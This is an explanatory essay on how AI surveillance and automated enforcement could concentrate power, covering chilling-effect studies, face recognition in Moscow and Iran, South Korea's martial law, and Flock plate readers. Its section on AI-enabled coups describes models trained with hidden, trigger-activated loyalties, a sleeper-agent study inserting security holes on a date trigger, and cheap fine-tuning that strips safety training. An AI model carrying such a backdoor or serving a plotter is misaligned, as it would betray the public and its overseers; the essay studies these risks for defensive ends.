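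The result for whole cities is still a correlation and, as in the earlier study, cities that buy face recognition may differ in other ways. But two studies that used different counts of protests and measured cameras differently both found that cameras do little to reduce protest across a city unless police can identify the people in the pictures.

The sociologist Han Zhang argues in *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) that information alone does not prevent protest, and that dictators have relied on local police and neighbourhood workers to act on it. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that digital surveillance can discourage speech and identify opponents, but doubt that AI can predict and prevent opposition on a large scale. People who censor themselves also hide their opinions from the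 government's software.

### Reading less after Snowden

Researchers can count protests because they are public, but it is much harder to count the things people decide not to say or read. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency, and millions of people learned at the same time that the agency was watching the internet. Penney's 2016 article *Chilling Effects* used these revelations to test whether people became more careful about what they looked up.

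Penney took 48 terrorism terms, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. He collected monthly page views for the matching Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, over 81 million in all. He then fitted one trend to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. The second trend should continue the first if the disclosures had no effect, and start lower, slope downwards, or both if they scared readers away.

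*Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney was a fellow, reports that views fell by nearly 30%. Penney had also asked 415 internet users to rate how private each topic was, and views fell more for the topics they considered most sensitive. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026) adds that the drop was both short-term and long-term.

This is some of the best evidence of a chilling effect, because it records what people did rather than what they told a researcher, and because reading an encyclopedia is lawful. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of Snowden's disclosures from that of other events around mid-2013. The Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier probably sent many readers to articles about terrorism, so part of the fall could be a return to normal. That would not easily explain a lasting drop,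 though, or why the most sensitive topics lost the most readers.

*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other studies of the same event with similar findings. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people in 41 countries made fewer Google searches for sensitive terms after the disclosures. Rosso and colleagues found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, rose strongly.

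### Reminding people that someone is watching

Experiments can separate the effect of surveillance from that of other news because researchers randomly choose who is told about the surveillance. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023, less than two years after hundreds of people died there in clashes between soldiers and protesters.

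Karpa told some randomly chosen survey respondents that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, assured others that encryption would keep their answers confidential, and gave a third group only the standard instructions. Karpa then asked everyone whether three things were justified: joining protests for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, and Russia's war in Ukraine. Respondents could answer yes or no, or say they preferred not to answer.

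The reminder of surveillance increased refusals by 3.3 percentage points on average. Refusals rose most on the question about protest, from 28.6% to 32.6%. They also rose by 3.2 points on the question about the war and 2.5 points on the one about sanctions, but the statistical evidence for both is weaker, and the sanctions result could be due to chance. The reminder had no effect on a harmless question about long working hours. The promise of encryption made no measurable difference.

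Refusals rose by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media, but by only 0.9 points among those who did not. Karpa suggests that the first group had a better idea of which opinions were dangerous. Alternatively, the second group may have refused so often without the reminder that it could hardly make them more cautious.

The three-point effect is from adding a short reminder for people who already live with surveillance, so it does not show that surveillance itself has little effect. Even without the reminder, more than a quarter of respondents would not say what they thought about protest. Some may have had no opinion, but others were probably already censoring themselves, and the experiment cannot show how many.

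Silence can also make a government's policies look more popular than they are. On the question about Ukraine, the reminder reduced the share who called the war unjustified by about four points, while the share who called it justified rose by about one. The evidence that answers to that question changed is fairly weak, but the direction would make sense if opponents of the war were more frightened than supporters.

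Over six weeks in 2023, Festic and colleagues sent 19 prompts to 827 internet users in Switzerland. Each time, participants were randomly assigned to read about data collection or about something else on the same topic. For example, one version of an article covered new abortion bans in American states, and the other covered women deleting period-tracking apps for fear that the authorities could use the data against them.

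After reading the version about data collection, participants were slightly less comfortable sharing an opinion online, by 0.17 on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to search for or disclose sensitive information. But people who happened to read more of these articles over the six weeks were not consistently more inhibited than those who read fewer, so the effect may wear off quickly. The articles only slightly increased participants' feeling of being watched, from 3.69 to 3.77 on a five-point scale.

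Some studies find no chilling effect, or something close to the opposite. Festic and colleagues list several:

- Mak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong before and after the national security law came into force, and found no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they responded by guarding their privacy more carefully and became more politically active.
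- Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) taught 500 students in Austria about data collection, and the students did not change their behaviour.
- Maaß and colleagues (2024) compared more than seven million Facebook comments from before and after Germany's law against online hate speech. They found slightly more deleted comments but no other sign of self-censorship.

The German law forced platforms to remove posts and was not a surveillance measure, so that study is only indirect evidence. The Hong Kong study is more relevant, but surveys are poor at reaching people who have fled or are in prison, and frightened people may hide their fear from an interviewer. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that fear always makes people passive.

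None of these experiments separates the effect of AI surveillance from that of older kinds. In a 2025 book, also called *Chilling Effects*, Penney develops a theory of why surveillance makes people conform. The 2026 essay on Schneier on Security uses this theory to argue that AI surveillance will have a much stronger effect because it combines several things that each make people more cautious: it is constant, addresses people personally, leaves them unsure what will count against them, and has official power behind it. This is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by telling some people that officials may read their messages and others that AI reads all of them, then comparing what they write.

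A later survey by Penney, cited in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), gives some support to the claim about personal threats. Respondents said that a legal threat aimed at them personally, or certainty that the government was watching, would silence them more than a general law would.

The same paper develops a mathematical model of how people respond to being watched by an authority, depending on how well it watches, how severely it punishes and how much dissent it tolerates. When surveillance is patchy, people can reduce their risk of punishment by toning down their criticism. Perfect surveillance catches everyone who goes beyond what the authority tolerates, so toning down criticism helps only if it brings them within the permitted limit. The boldest people then say exactly what they want and accept the punishment, while everyone else says only what is allowed.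 The model therefore predicts that better surveillance will silence more people but leave some openly defiant.

### Preventive detention in the Moscow metro

On 13 March 2022 Yulia Zhivtsova, an English teacher, entered the Moscow metro on her way to meet friends at a shopping mall. Two police officers stopped her on the platform and called her by her full name. They had a photograph on their phones from her detention at an anti-war protest the month before, but they hesitated because her hair was now a different colour. Another protest was taking place that day. She wasn't planning to go, but they held her for a few hours.

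Loucaides reports that OVD-Info, a Russian group that tracks political persecution, had documented 595 cases since 2021 in which the authorities used face recognition against dissenters. In 141 of these, all after the invasion of Ukraine, police detained activists in the metro as a precaution.

Police detain someone at a protest and take her picture, which goes onto a watchlist. On the day of the next protest, the metro's face recognition system, Sfera, identifies her at a station, and officers hold her until the protest is over, without needing to charge her. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) reports that Sania and colleagues treat this as an example of police taking over an administrative system, because passengers also use Sfera to pay their fares.

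A person can stay on such a list after the authorities have punished him. A man whom Loucaides calls Andrei Markov wrote "no war" on a map in a metro carriage. Four days later, police stopped him at the metro, held him for 40 hours and showed him a video of himself doing it. He paid a fine, but an officer stopped him again the next time he tried to take the metro. Markov explained that he had already paid, but the officer replied that this was not his problem, and Markov no longer uses the metro.

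Mass protest in Russia collapsed during these years. OVD-Info counted more than 20,000 political arrests in 2022, when anti-war protests peaked, and by 2023 there were few protests left. Stanislav Seleznev, a lawyer who defends Russians' digital rights, thinks face recognition contributed, along with harsher laws. A protester fined in 2021 said fear of the cameras was one of the main reasons for the lack of protests in Moscow.

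The cameras' contribution is hard to measure. The 595 documented cases are few compared with 20,000 arrests, although the true number must be higher, since police rarely mention face recognition in court papers. New laws also made public criticism of the war punishable by up to five years in prison, which would have kept many people at home even without cameras. Researchers might be able to separate the two effects, because the laws applied to the whole country at once, whereas face recognition spread from five regions in 2021 to about 62 by early 2024. If protest fell faster in the regions that got face recognition first, the cameras probably contributed.

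### Iran's dress code

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old whom police had arrested over her headscarf, died in custody, and protests spread across the country. A few weeks before her death, the government had announced that it would use face recognition to identify women who broke the law on public transport, by comparing their pictures with the national identity card database. In April 2023 the police chief said that offenders would get a warning and then go to court.

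That spring a woman whom Loucaides calls Maryam sat in the courtyard of a Tehran café with her hair uncovered. Several months later she received a court summons. She planned to say the authorities had the wrong person, but an official showed her a photograph of herself at the café. She signed a statement that her scarf had slipped, and paid a fine.

Maryam is sure that software identified her, because she could think of no other way it could have happened. But when another woman in court that day complained about her photograph, the judge replied that the photographers were only doing their job, so people were taking at least some of the pictures. The authorities also had other ways to identify people. They published photographs of suspects online and asked the public to name them, and they ran an app, Nazer, through which people could report women for breaking the dress code.

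Azin Mohajerin of Miaan Group, a human rights organisation, worked with volunteers to document arrests after the protests. They found that police had arrested people at home, but found no proof that face recognition had led police to them. Azam Jangravi, a researcher at Citizen Lab, concluded that Iran could not yet use the technology widely and was mostly using it to intimidate people. But commuters in Mashhad reported that a screen in the metro showed their names and photographs after they passed a camera, and the authorities confirmed that they were using the technology.

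Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International argues that the threat alone can keep women from protesting, whether or not the system exists. The threat does deter some women, but Maryam continued to go out with her hair uncovered, watching for photographers. She said of the fine that "we pay for our freedom", though she worried that the next penalty might be worse. Many other women also continued to defy the rule, and in December 2024 the government held back a much harsher dress-code law just before it was due to take effect.

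### Fear, capacity and numbers

Neither country offers a clean test, but comparing them helps explain why surveillance may have worked better in Moscow. Moscow had greater capacity, with a working system at stations that most residents use and police who were ready to act on its alerts. Iran's government announced more than it could do. Women who go out uncovered every day and see most others go unpunished will eventually notice this, so the government's threats probably deter them less over time.

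The penalties differed too. Maryam could afford her fine. When police detained Zhivtsova a second time, at a metro station on her way home from a dance class, they noticed that she now had "No to war" tattooed on her hand and charged her with discrediting the military. She was fined about $540 and left Russia because she feared prison if police caught her with the tattoo again. In Becker's terms, cameras raise the chance of punishment, but people also respond to how severe it is.

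The number of people involved may matter most. Suppose a state can punish 1,000 people a week. If 2,000 people break a rule, each faces a 50% chance of punishment that week. If a million people break it, the chance is 0.1%, which most of them can ignore. Face recognition makes it much easier to find offenders, but each case still takes up court time, as Maryam's did, unless the state also automates the penalty. Iran was trying to change what a large part of the population did every day, whereas Moscow's police only had to keep known protesters away from particular places on particular days.

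Detaining a few people can have a large effect because most people will protest only if others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. The first will riot alone, the second will join if one other person is rioting, the third if two are, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the police had detained the first person in the metro, the second would have had nobody to join, and no riot would have started. Real crowds are less neatly ordered, and someone else might well have started the riot. But the example shows how 141 preventive detentions could have kept far more than 141 people from protesting, and why a small rise in self-censorship might matter more than Karpa's three points suggest.

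## Why automated enforcement could let fewer people hold power

Face recognition picked out Yulia Zhivtsova in the Moscow metro, but two police officers still had to stop her, and they could have let her go. Rulers depend on many soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist about it. If machines did their work, a ruler could stay in power with the support of far fewer people.

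### What helpers cost a ruler

Selectorate theory explains how much a ruler has to give away in return for support. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who could become one of the ruler's essential supporters, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler needs. The coalition may be around half the voters in a democracy, and a few thousand officers and party officials in a dictatorship.

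A supporter who thinks of backing a challenger has to ask whether the challenger would still want him afterwards. Suppose the selectorate has *S* members, a ruler needs *W* of them, and there is an amount *R* to share out each year. If a challenger would pick his coalition at random and give it everything, then in a stripped-down version of the theory:

value of switching sides = (*W* / *S*) × (*R* / *W*) = *R* / *S*

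The present ruler must give each essential supporter slightly more than that and keeps the rest. The table applies this to a ruler with $1 billion a year.

| Supporters he needs | People who could fill those places | Each supporter's price | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100,000 | $10,000 | $500 million |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | $10,000 | $990 million |
| 100 | 200 | $5 million | $500 million |

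A ruler who needs the support of only 1,000 out of 100,000 people to stay in power can keep nearly everything for himself, because each supporter knows he is easy to replace. The ruler also has less reason to pay for schools and honest courts, which cost far more per supporter when he has to please 1,000 people instead of 50,000. But if he replaces his army with machines that need 100 engineers, and only 200 people in the country can do that job, the engineers are hard to replace and can demand as much as the army did.

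Automation therefore helps a ruler most when it makes his remaining helpers easy to replace. *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, a law review article, discusses how police officers could lose core skills as machines take over parts of their work, and how forces might then be organised very differently. If officers only had to go where software sent them, many more people could do the job.

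Helpers also have to guess what the other helpers will do. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is mainly a coordination problem. Most officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid a war inside the army. If ten colonels each expect the other nine to accept a new leader, each is safest accepting him, even if all ten dislike him, but resisting is safer if they expect the others to resist. Plotters therefore try to seize the broadcasting station early and announce that they have already won. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take a country because they persuaded other forces not to intervene.

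### Tokson's argument

Tokson argues that automated policing makes authoritarian rule easier in three ways. First, a commander who wants a monopoly of force in an area has fewer officers to win over if machines do most of the policing. At the extreme, one person who controlled the machines could dominate the area without any human allies. This applies to a county sheriff as much as to a president, and Tokson thinks local officials with few colleagues watching them would be especially tempted to enrich themselves.

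He also argues that soldiers in a democracy are likely to hesitate before they fire on peaceful protesters, whereas a machine built to obey will fire when ordered to. Such a machine also won't report abuses. Edward Snowden could reveal what the National Security Agency was doing because the agency needed people to run its computers.

Finally, automation makes surveillance cheaper. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and roughly twice as many informers, or one person for every 60 or so residents. Software could do much of the listening for a tiny fraction of the cost. It could also monitor the ruler's own officers, which would make a coup harder for everyone except the people who control the surveillance. A ruler has most reason to fear those officers. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional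 means between 1946 and 2008, and found that coups removed about two-thirds of them and popular uprisings about a tenth.

A little evidence already supports the argument that automated enforcement needs fewer people. Chinese police departments hired fewer people after buying face recognition. But they also moved recruits to desk jobs, and people in those jobs can still refuse orders and leak information.

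### South Korea, 3 December 2024

Tokson's example of human restraint comes from South Korea. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, where staff and lawmakers barricaded the doors. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle. He pulled it back and pointed it at her. She asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed down.

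Officers who were not being filmed probably did more to stop Yoon. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) reports that Yoon declared martial law at 22:27. At 22:46 the special forces asked Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace over Seoul, to let their helicopters through. He refused three times because they would not clearly explain the flight's purpose. The helicopters landed at 23:40, about 40 minutes late, and by 01:02 enough lawmakers had reached the chamber to vote to end martial law.

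Others refused or stalled that night:

- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, whose orders were to bring the lawmakers out, told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where the National Assembly stands.
- Colonel Yoon Bi-na and all six of her colleagues in a military legal office objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers.
- Soldiers sent to the commission anyway passed the time eating instant noodles at a convenience store, according to a lawmaker's account in The Korea Times (2024).
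- A brigade commander at the National Assembly kept the live ammunition in his own possession, as The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) recounts.

But many people did what Yoon wanted. Newsday (2025) reports that the Constitutional Court removed the police chief, Cho Ji-ho, for sending hundreds of officers to support martial law and trying to keep lawmakers out of the chamber. Yet Won credits him with ignoring an order to arrest lawmakers. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, sent his troops to parliament, but says in Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) that he then defied an order he judged "clearly illegal". A court still gave him nine years in prison, the shortest of five sentences reported in The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Open protest was even rarer,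 and only one civil servant resigned during the martial law, according to The Star's *How South Korea's brief martial law upended lives* (2025).

Yoon also failed for reasons other than disobedience. The Diplomat quotes a retired general who said field commanders got orders as vague as "occupy the National Assembly", with no instructions on how. Just Security emphasises the citizens and lawmakers who blocked the entrances, and how quickly parliament voted. But these explanations partly depend on each other. If the helicopters had landed at 23:00, the soldiers would have met fewer lawmakers and a smaller crowd.

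The episode therefore supports a more modest version of Tokson's claim. Human helpers rarely mutiny, but they ask questions, wait and interpret orders narrowly, which can be enough when a few minutes matter. A lawmaker quoted in Semafor's *South Korea’s military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) described the troops as "soft-pedaling" their orders, perhaps because they knew that prosecutors had gone after participants in earlier coups. Future officers have another reason to hesitate, because Yoon has since received a life sentence, as Connor (2026) reports in *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*. An appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027. The threat of prison can deter soldiers from carrying out orders, but if drones replaced them, it would deter only whoever commands the drones.

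### How much the number of helpers matters

Suppose an order succeeds only if 20 commanders all comply, and each has a 90% chance of complying. If they decide independently, the chance of success is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With three commanders it is 0.9^3, or about 73%, which is about six times as high even though each commander is no more likely to comply.

Real commanders do not decide independently, because they phone each other, watch the same television and try to guess who will win. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. In a standard version, 65% continued to the highest voltage. When two other participants, secretly working for Milgram, refused to go on, only 10% went that far. Some volunteers probably suspected the shocks were fake, but that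 was true in both versions, so it does not easily explain the difference.

Suppose that on half of all such nights the coup looks likely to succeed, and each commander complies with probability 99%. On the other half it looks doomed, and each complies with probability 81%. The average probability is still 90%.

| What the order needs | Success if commanders decide independently | Success if they share the same hopes and doubts |
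|---|---|---|
| All 20 of 20 commanders | 12% | 42% |
| Any 15 of 20 commanders | 99% | 92% |
| All 3 of 3 commanders | 73% | 75% |

If the helpers tend to obey or refuse together, that helps the plotters when all 20 are essential, because everyone is more likely to obey at once. It hurts the plotters when they can do without five, because more than five may refuse at once. So the simple calculation exaggerates how much protection a large number of helpers gives, and it applies only to helpers whom nobody can bypass. Colonel Kim was close to being one, since the helicopters needed his permission. The army's 1st Corps could be bypassed. Its legal director called the order it received illegal and it sent no troops, but by Won's account other corps did.

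Decisions are most correlated when they are made by copies of the same model. A thousand drones that run the same model will probably all obey an order or all refuse it, so they are equivalent to one commander. Whoever decides how that model behaves has more influence over the outcome than any of the 20 commanders had.

### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine what this could mean for a whole country. Davidson explains the argument at length in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on the podcast AXRP that starts with how people stage coups without AI. The paper is about AI much more capable than today's, which could replace most soldiers, officials and researchers, and it identifies three sources of danger.

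Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves. Army officers usually swear an oath to a constitution, but nothing forces a government to build an equivalent into its software. A president could order military AI to follow the president's instructions, and could do so openly, presenting the order as a way to keep the machines under firm control.

Hidden loyalties in AI models could also let fewer people hold power. Someone with access to a model's training could teach it to behave normally until some condition holds, such as a date or a code phrase, and then to serve that person. If the model later helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed that training can make a model's behaviour depend on such a condition. They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when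 it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

Inspectors have had some success at finding hidden objectives in AI models. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its parameters or training data, did not. A government that buys AI as a service is in much the same position as the fourth team. The hidden objective was also fairly harmless, and nobody skilled was trying to protect it.

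The remaining danger is that a few people at one company or agency could have exclusive access to AI far better than everyone else's. They could use it to plan a coup, find weaknesses in military software or design weapons before others could respond. 80,000 Hours adds that a group with a large enough lead in hacking could take over or disable many military systems at once. It also describes a group using superhuman strategy and persuasion to overpower a country, but regards this more extreme possibility as closer to science fiction.

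80,000 Hours acknowledges that mature democracies have had almost no coups. But past coups all needed many human helpers, so this record is weaker evidence about a future in which a coup might not need them. Armed forces have good reasons to be careful with weapons that might turn on them, but rivalry between countries could push them to adopt such weapons before testing them properly.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to ban helping with coups, both in the rules their models learn and in their contracts with governments. They also want companies to test models for hidden loyalties, protect them from tampering, and disclose what their best systems can do and how their own staff use them. They say governments should require official AI to obey the law, and should prevent any one person or supplier from controlling most of the military's AI. Several of these measures would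 make a plotter need other people's help again. If three companies supply an army's AI and each has its own auditors, a plotter has to corrupt all three or make do with part of the army.

### Whom an automated force still needs

Nobody could stage such a coup today, because most police AI analyses information and people still do the coercing. Tokson describes Chinese robots that recognise a wanted person and follow them until officers arrive, although a few models can knock a suspect over or fire a net. The robots that New York's police have tried mainly carry cameras and sensors.

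Even when people stay in the process, they may restrain it much less. Bernard writes that Sania and colleagues found that Lavender, a system that recommends targets to the Israeli military, let its users act on recommendations without much human review. A soldier approving a name on a screen could refuse, but he has far less reason to than one facing an unarmed woman.

Many penalties need no physical force. Robodebt's software calculated supposed overpayments, which the Australian government then demanded back, and Chinese booking software blocks people on the court blacklist from buying high-speed train tickets. A government that could freeze a critic's bank account, cancel her passport and lock her out of her job would rarely need soldiers to punish her. These penalties are already more automated than street policing, so this part of Tokson's argument already applies. But they work much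 better against a single critic than against a crowd that has already surrounded the seat of government.

An automated force would also need electricity, spare parts, chips and software updates, and the engineers and suppliers who provide them might refuse. In 2026 Anthropic would not let the US Department of Defense use its model Claude without restrictions, including for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. A refusal by a chip factory or a power station could be even harder to overcome, since a country may have only one supplier for some parts and that supplier may be abroad.

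However, these helpers are less likely than soldiers to refuse. Work on a power station looks the same whether the electricity runs a hospital or a fleet of police drones, so the workers may never learn that they are taking part. They are also far from the victims. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell from 65% to 30% when volunteers had to press the other person's hand onto the shock plate. When someone else pulled the lever and the volunteer only helped with the paperwork, 37 out of 40 continued to the end. Refusal also takes effect slowly. Engineers who stop work can bring down an automated force after weeks or months, as parts fail and software ages, but Yoon's attempt lasted about six hours.

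A cautious plotter might also hesitate to replace everyone who could restrain the machines, because nobody would be left to help him if the machines stopped obeying.

### Machines that refuse

Tokson assumes that automated systems will obey their commanders, but developers could train them to refuse illegal orders from a president. Developers already train language models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a biological weapon.

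Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues develop this idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would loyally break the law for whoever employs them. Human officials have legal duties of their own, so an order from above does not excuse a crime. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to give AI agents similar duties, without treating them as persons with rights, and to forbid governments to use agents in important roles unless those agents would obey the law. An agent that met this standard would refuse every illegal order and, unlike a human official, would have no pension to lose by refusing.

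Some of the refusals in South Korea would have been easy to automate. Colonel Kim turned the helicopters away because no clear purpose had been given for the flight, and air traffic software could apply that rule. Other cases need more judgement. The South Korean constitution allows a president to declare martial law in an emergency, and an officer that night had minutes to decide whether this declaration was valid, a question the Constitutional Court did not settle until April 2025. A model would also depend on what its commander told it. If the commander typed that armed infiltrators had seized parliament, a drone outside might be unable to check.

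A bigger weakness is that whoever controls the training can change the model. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) removed much of the safety training from one of OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ten harmful examples and less than 20 cents' worth of computing. Newer models are better protected against retraining by customers, but a government that holds a model's parameters can still retrain it. Yoon had no such way to change Colonel Kim between 22:46 and 23:40. He could have replaced Kim, but he would have needed a successor willing to obey and somebody to carry out the dismissal.

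Law-following AI would make an illegal order harder to carry out only if the person who gives the orders cannot also rewrite the model. Otherwise, a ruler would need to win over only the few people who can install an update. Preventing this requires someone else to approve changes, such as a court, a committee of parliament or several officials who each hold part of a cryptographic key. Automation could then restrain a ruler better than an army in which most officers obey.

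### What a feared ruler cannot find out

Even a ruler whose machines carry out every order may not know whom to use them against. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him what they think, so he cannot be sure whether they support him. Suppose 30% of citizens oppose him and one opponent in ten dares to say so online. His software finds critical posts from 3% of citizens. A year later 60% oppose him, but people are more afraid and only one opponent in 20 speaks up, so the software still finds critical posts from 3%.

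Better software cannot recover what people leave out of their posts. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma* that repression makes a government's AI less accurate because people who censor themselves give it less to learn from. In Karpa's survey in Kazakhstan, a reminder of surveillance made people less willing to give their views on protest. A sudden revolt may therefore surprise a ruler, and the Stasi's enormous files did not prevent the collapse of communist rule in East Germany in 1989.

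But a modern state can collect much more than opinions. It can see whom people phone, where they go and what they buy, and few citizens can fake all of that for years. AI could also let a dictator query the raw reports himself instead of relying on officials who tell him what he wants to hear, provided nobody had trained the model to please him. And he does not need to know how many people hate him if he can stop them from acting together. The dilemma is most serious for a ruler who still depends on human helpers, because his officers have the strongest reasons to hide their doubts and the best opportunity to act on them.

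## Who controls monitoring systems, and what restrains them

Law-following AI would restrain a ruler only if someone else had to approve changes to the model. Control over today's monitoring systems can be divided in a similar way, since different parties can hold the data, supply the software, set the watchlist or rule, and switch the system off.

The table shows who does each of these things in three arrangements: a police force renting cameras from a supplier, a government agency buying and combining personal data, and an AI developer scanning its own users' conversations.

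| | Police renting cameras | Agency joining commercial data | Developer scanning conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the data | The supplier, for many police forces | Data brokers, then the agency and its contractor | The developer |
| Supplies the software | The supplier | A contractor such as Palantir | The developer |
| Sets the watchlist or rule | Police forces, and any officer who types in a search | The agency | The developer |
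| Can switch it off | The police, the council that pays, or the supplier | The agency, legislators or a court | The developer, legislators or a court |

The developer has most of the control over its own system, but it can't arrest anyone, and its users can switch to another provider. Control over the police cameras is spread much more widely, but one officer can usually run a search alone, so this doesn't protect drivers the way it would if several people had to agree to each search. Suppose 500 police forces can search one another's cameras, and each has an independent 1% chance in any year of employing someone who would use them to follow an ex-girlfriend. The chance that at least one force employs such a person that year is 1 − 0.99^500, or over 99%.

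### How a plate search crosses the country

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, rents licence plate readers to American police forces, shops and homeowners' associations. Its software records each car's plate, make, colour and details such as a roof rack. Flock normally keeps this data for 30 days, and police can search it and receive alerts.

Each police force decides whether to keep its camera records to itself, share them with chosen neighbours, or share them with forces across the state or country. A force that wants to search nationally has to let the other forces search its own records. A council that buys 20 cameras to catch car thieves may not realise that it is also letting thousands of distant officers look up who drives through town.

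Those officers may be enforcing laws that the state where the cameras are rejects. In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas, which bans nearly all abortions, searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman and gave the reason that she had had an abortion. Some of the cameras were in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records later showed that his deputies had opened an investigation into the death of the fetus.

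Federal agencies have used the network too. An Illinois audit that summer found that Flock had given US border officials access to Illinois data, despite a state law against sharing it for immigration enforcement. Flock then paused its trial programmes with federal agencies, but a local officer could still run a search as a favour to a federal officer. Writing for the ACLU of Massachusetts, Epstein (2026) argues in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* that federal agencies often benefit when local police expand their surveillance.

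Some officers have searched Flock for private reasons. Prosecutors in Costa Mesa, California, accused a former officer of using it to find and follow his mistress and her other romantic interests, according to R Street's *Forget the Singularity*. The paper adds that the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law group, found 28 similar cases elsewhere. That is a small number for a network with so many users, but it includes only people who were caught.

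In Sedgwick, Kansas, the police chief searched 228 times for the cars of his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend. Flock's software prompts officers for a reason, and he entered false ones, such as a missing child. The software logged the searches but could not detect this, and in a small department the chief is the person who would normally check.

A watchlist can also be wrong when the cameras read plates correctly. Los Angeles's police inspector general examined two months of alerts from the city's 2,000 plate readers. R Street reports that 337 alerts correctly identified stolen cars, while in another 161 the camera read the plate correctly but the car was not stolen. About a third of these alerts therefore pointed officers to an innocent driver. Better plate-reading software would not have helped, because someone has to take a car off the list when its owner gets it back.

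### Cities that ended their contracts

Local politicians can stop the use of the cameras, and in 2026 many did. The city council in Fort Wayne, Indiana, voted 8–0 in August to stop using them after weeks of study and public comment (Green, *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*, 2026). Albany, California, let its Flock contract lapse in September and also rejected a smaller set of cameras from Motorola. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) describes concerns there about surveillance, particularly of immigrants.

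Other cities followed in the autumn:

- Newburgh, New York, voted to end its contract after months of emotional argument, according to Guerra (2026), in *Newburgh City Council votes to end Flock contract*.
- New Bedford, Massachusetts, gave Flock notice on 8 October that it would not renew, as Bianchi (2026), in *New Bedford confirms it won’t renew Flock license-plate reader contract*, reports.
- Renton, Washington, covered its 24 cameras and let the contract end on 2 November, according to KIRO 7's *City of Renton ends Flock camera contract* (2026).
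- Columbus, Ohio, will stop on 25 December after a year of misuse allegations, as Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026) reports.

San Diego has not gone as far. KOGO News' *City Council Votes To End Flock Camera Contract* (2026) describes a vote by a council committee, not the full council.

Surveillance cameras can keep running after a city ends its contract with the company that supplies them. In Plymouth, Minnesota, four police cars boxed in the motoring journalist Joel Feder after Flock's cameras wrongly flagged him. The city dropped Flock three months later (Feder 2026, *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped*). A month after that, the company still would not say when it would remove the hardware, so the police chief unplugged it (Feder 2026, *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*).

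Flock says some cities removed cameras because of strained public trust, not because the technology failed. That is probably true of most of them, and their councils voted to give up the cameras even though they help solve crimes. But about 122,000 plate readers still operate in the United States, and R Street thinks most councils are expanding their use. A Renton resident who drives to work through other towns may still pass many cameras that her own council does not control.

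### What the Fourth Amendment leaves out

The Fourth Amendment often requires American police to get a warrant from a judge before a search, but the courts decide what counts as a search. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that people generally lose this protection for information they hand to a company, such as a bank. In 1983 it ruled that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads.

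Both rules made more sense when following someone took a team of detectives. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court recognised this and required police to get a warrant before making a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. But it called its ruling narrow and said it was not questioning the use of ordinary security cameras.

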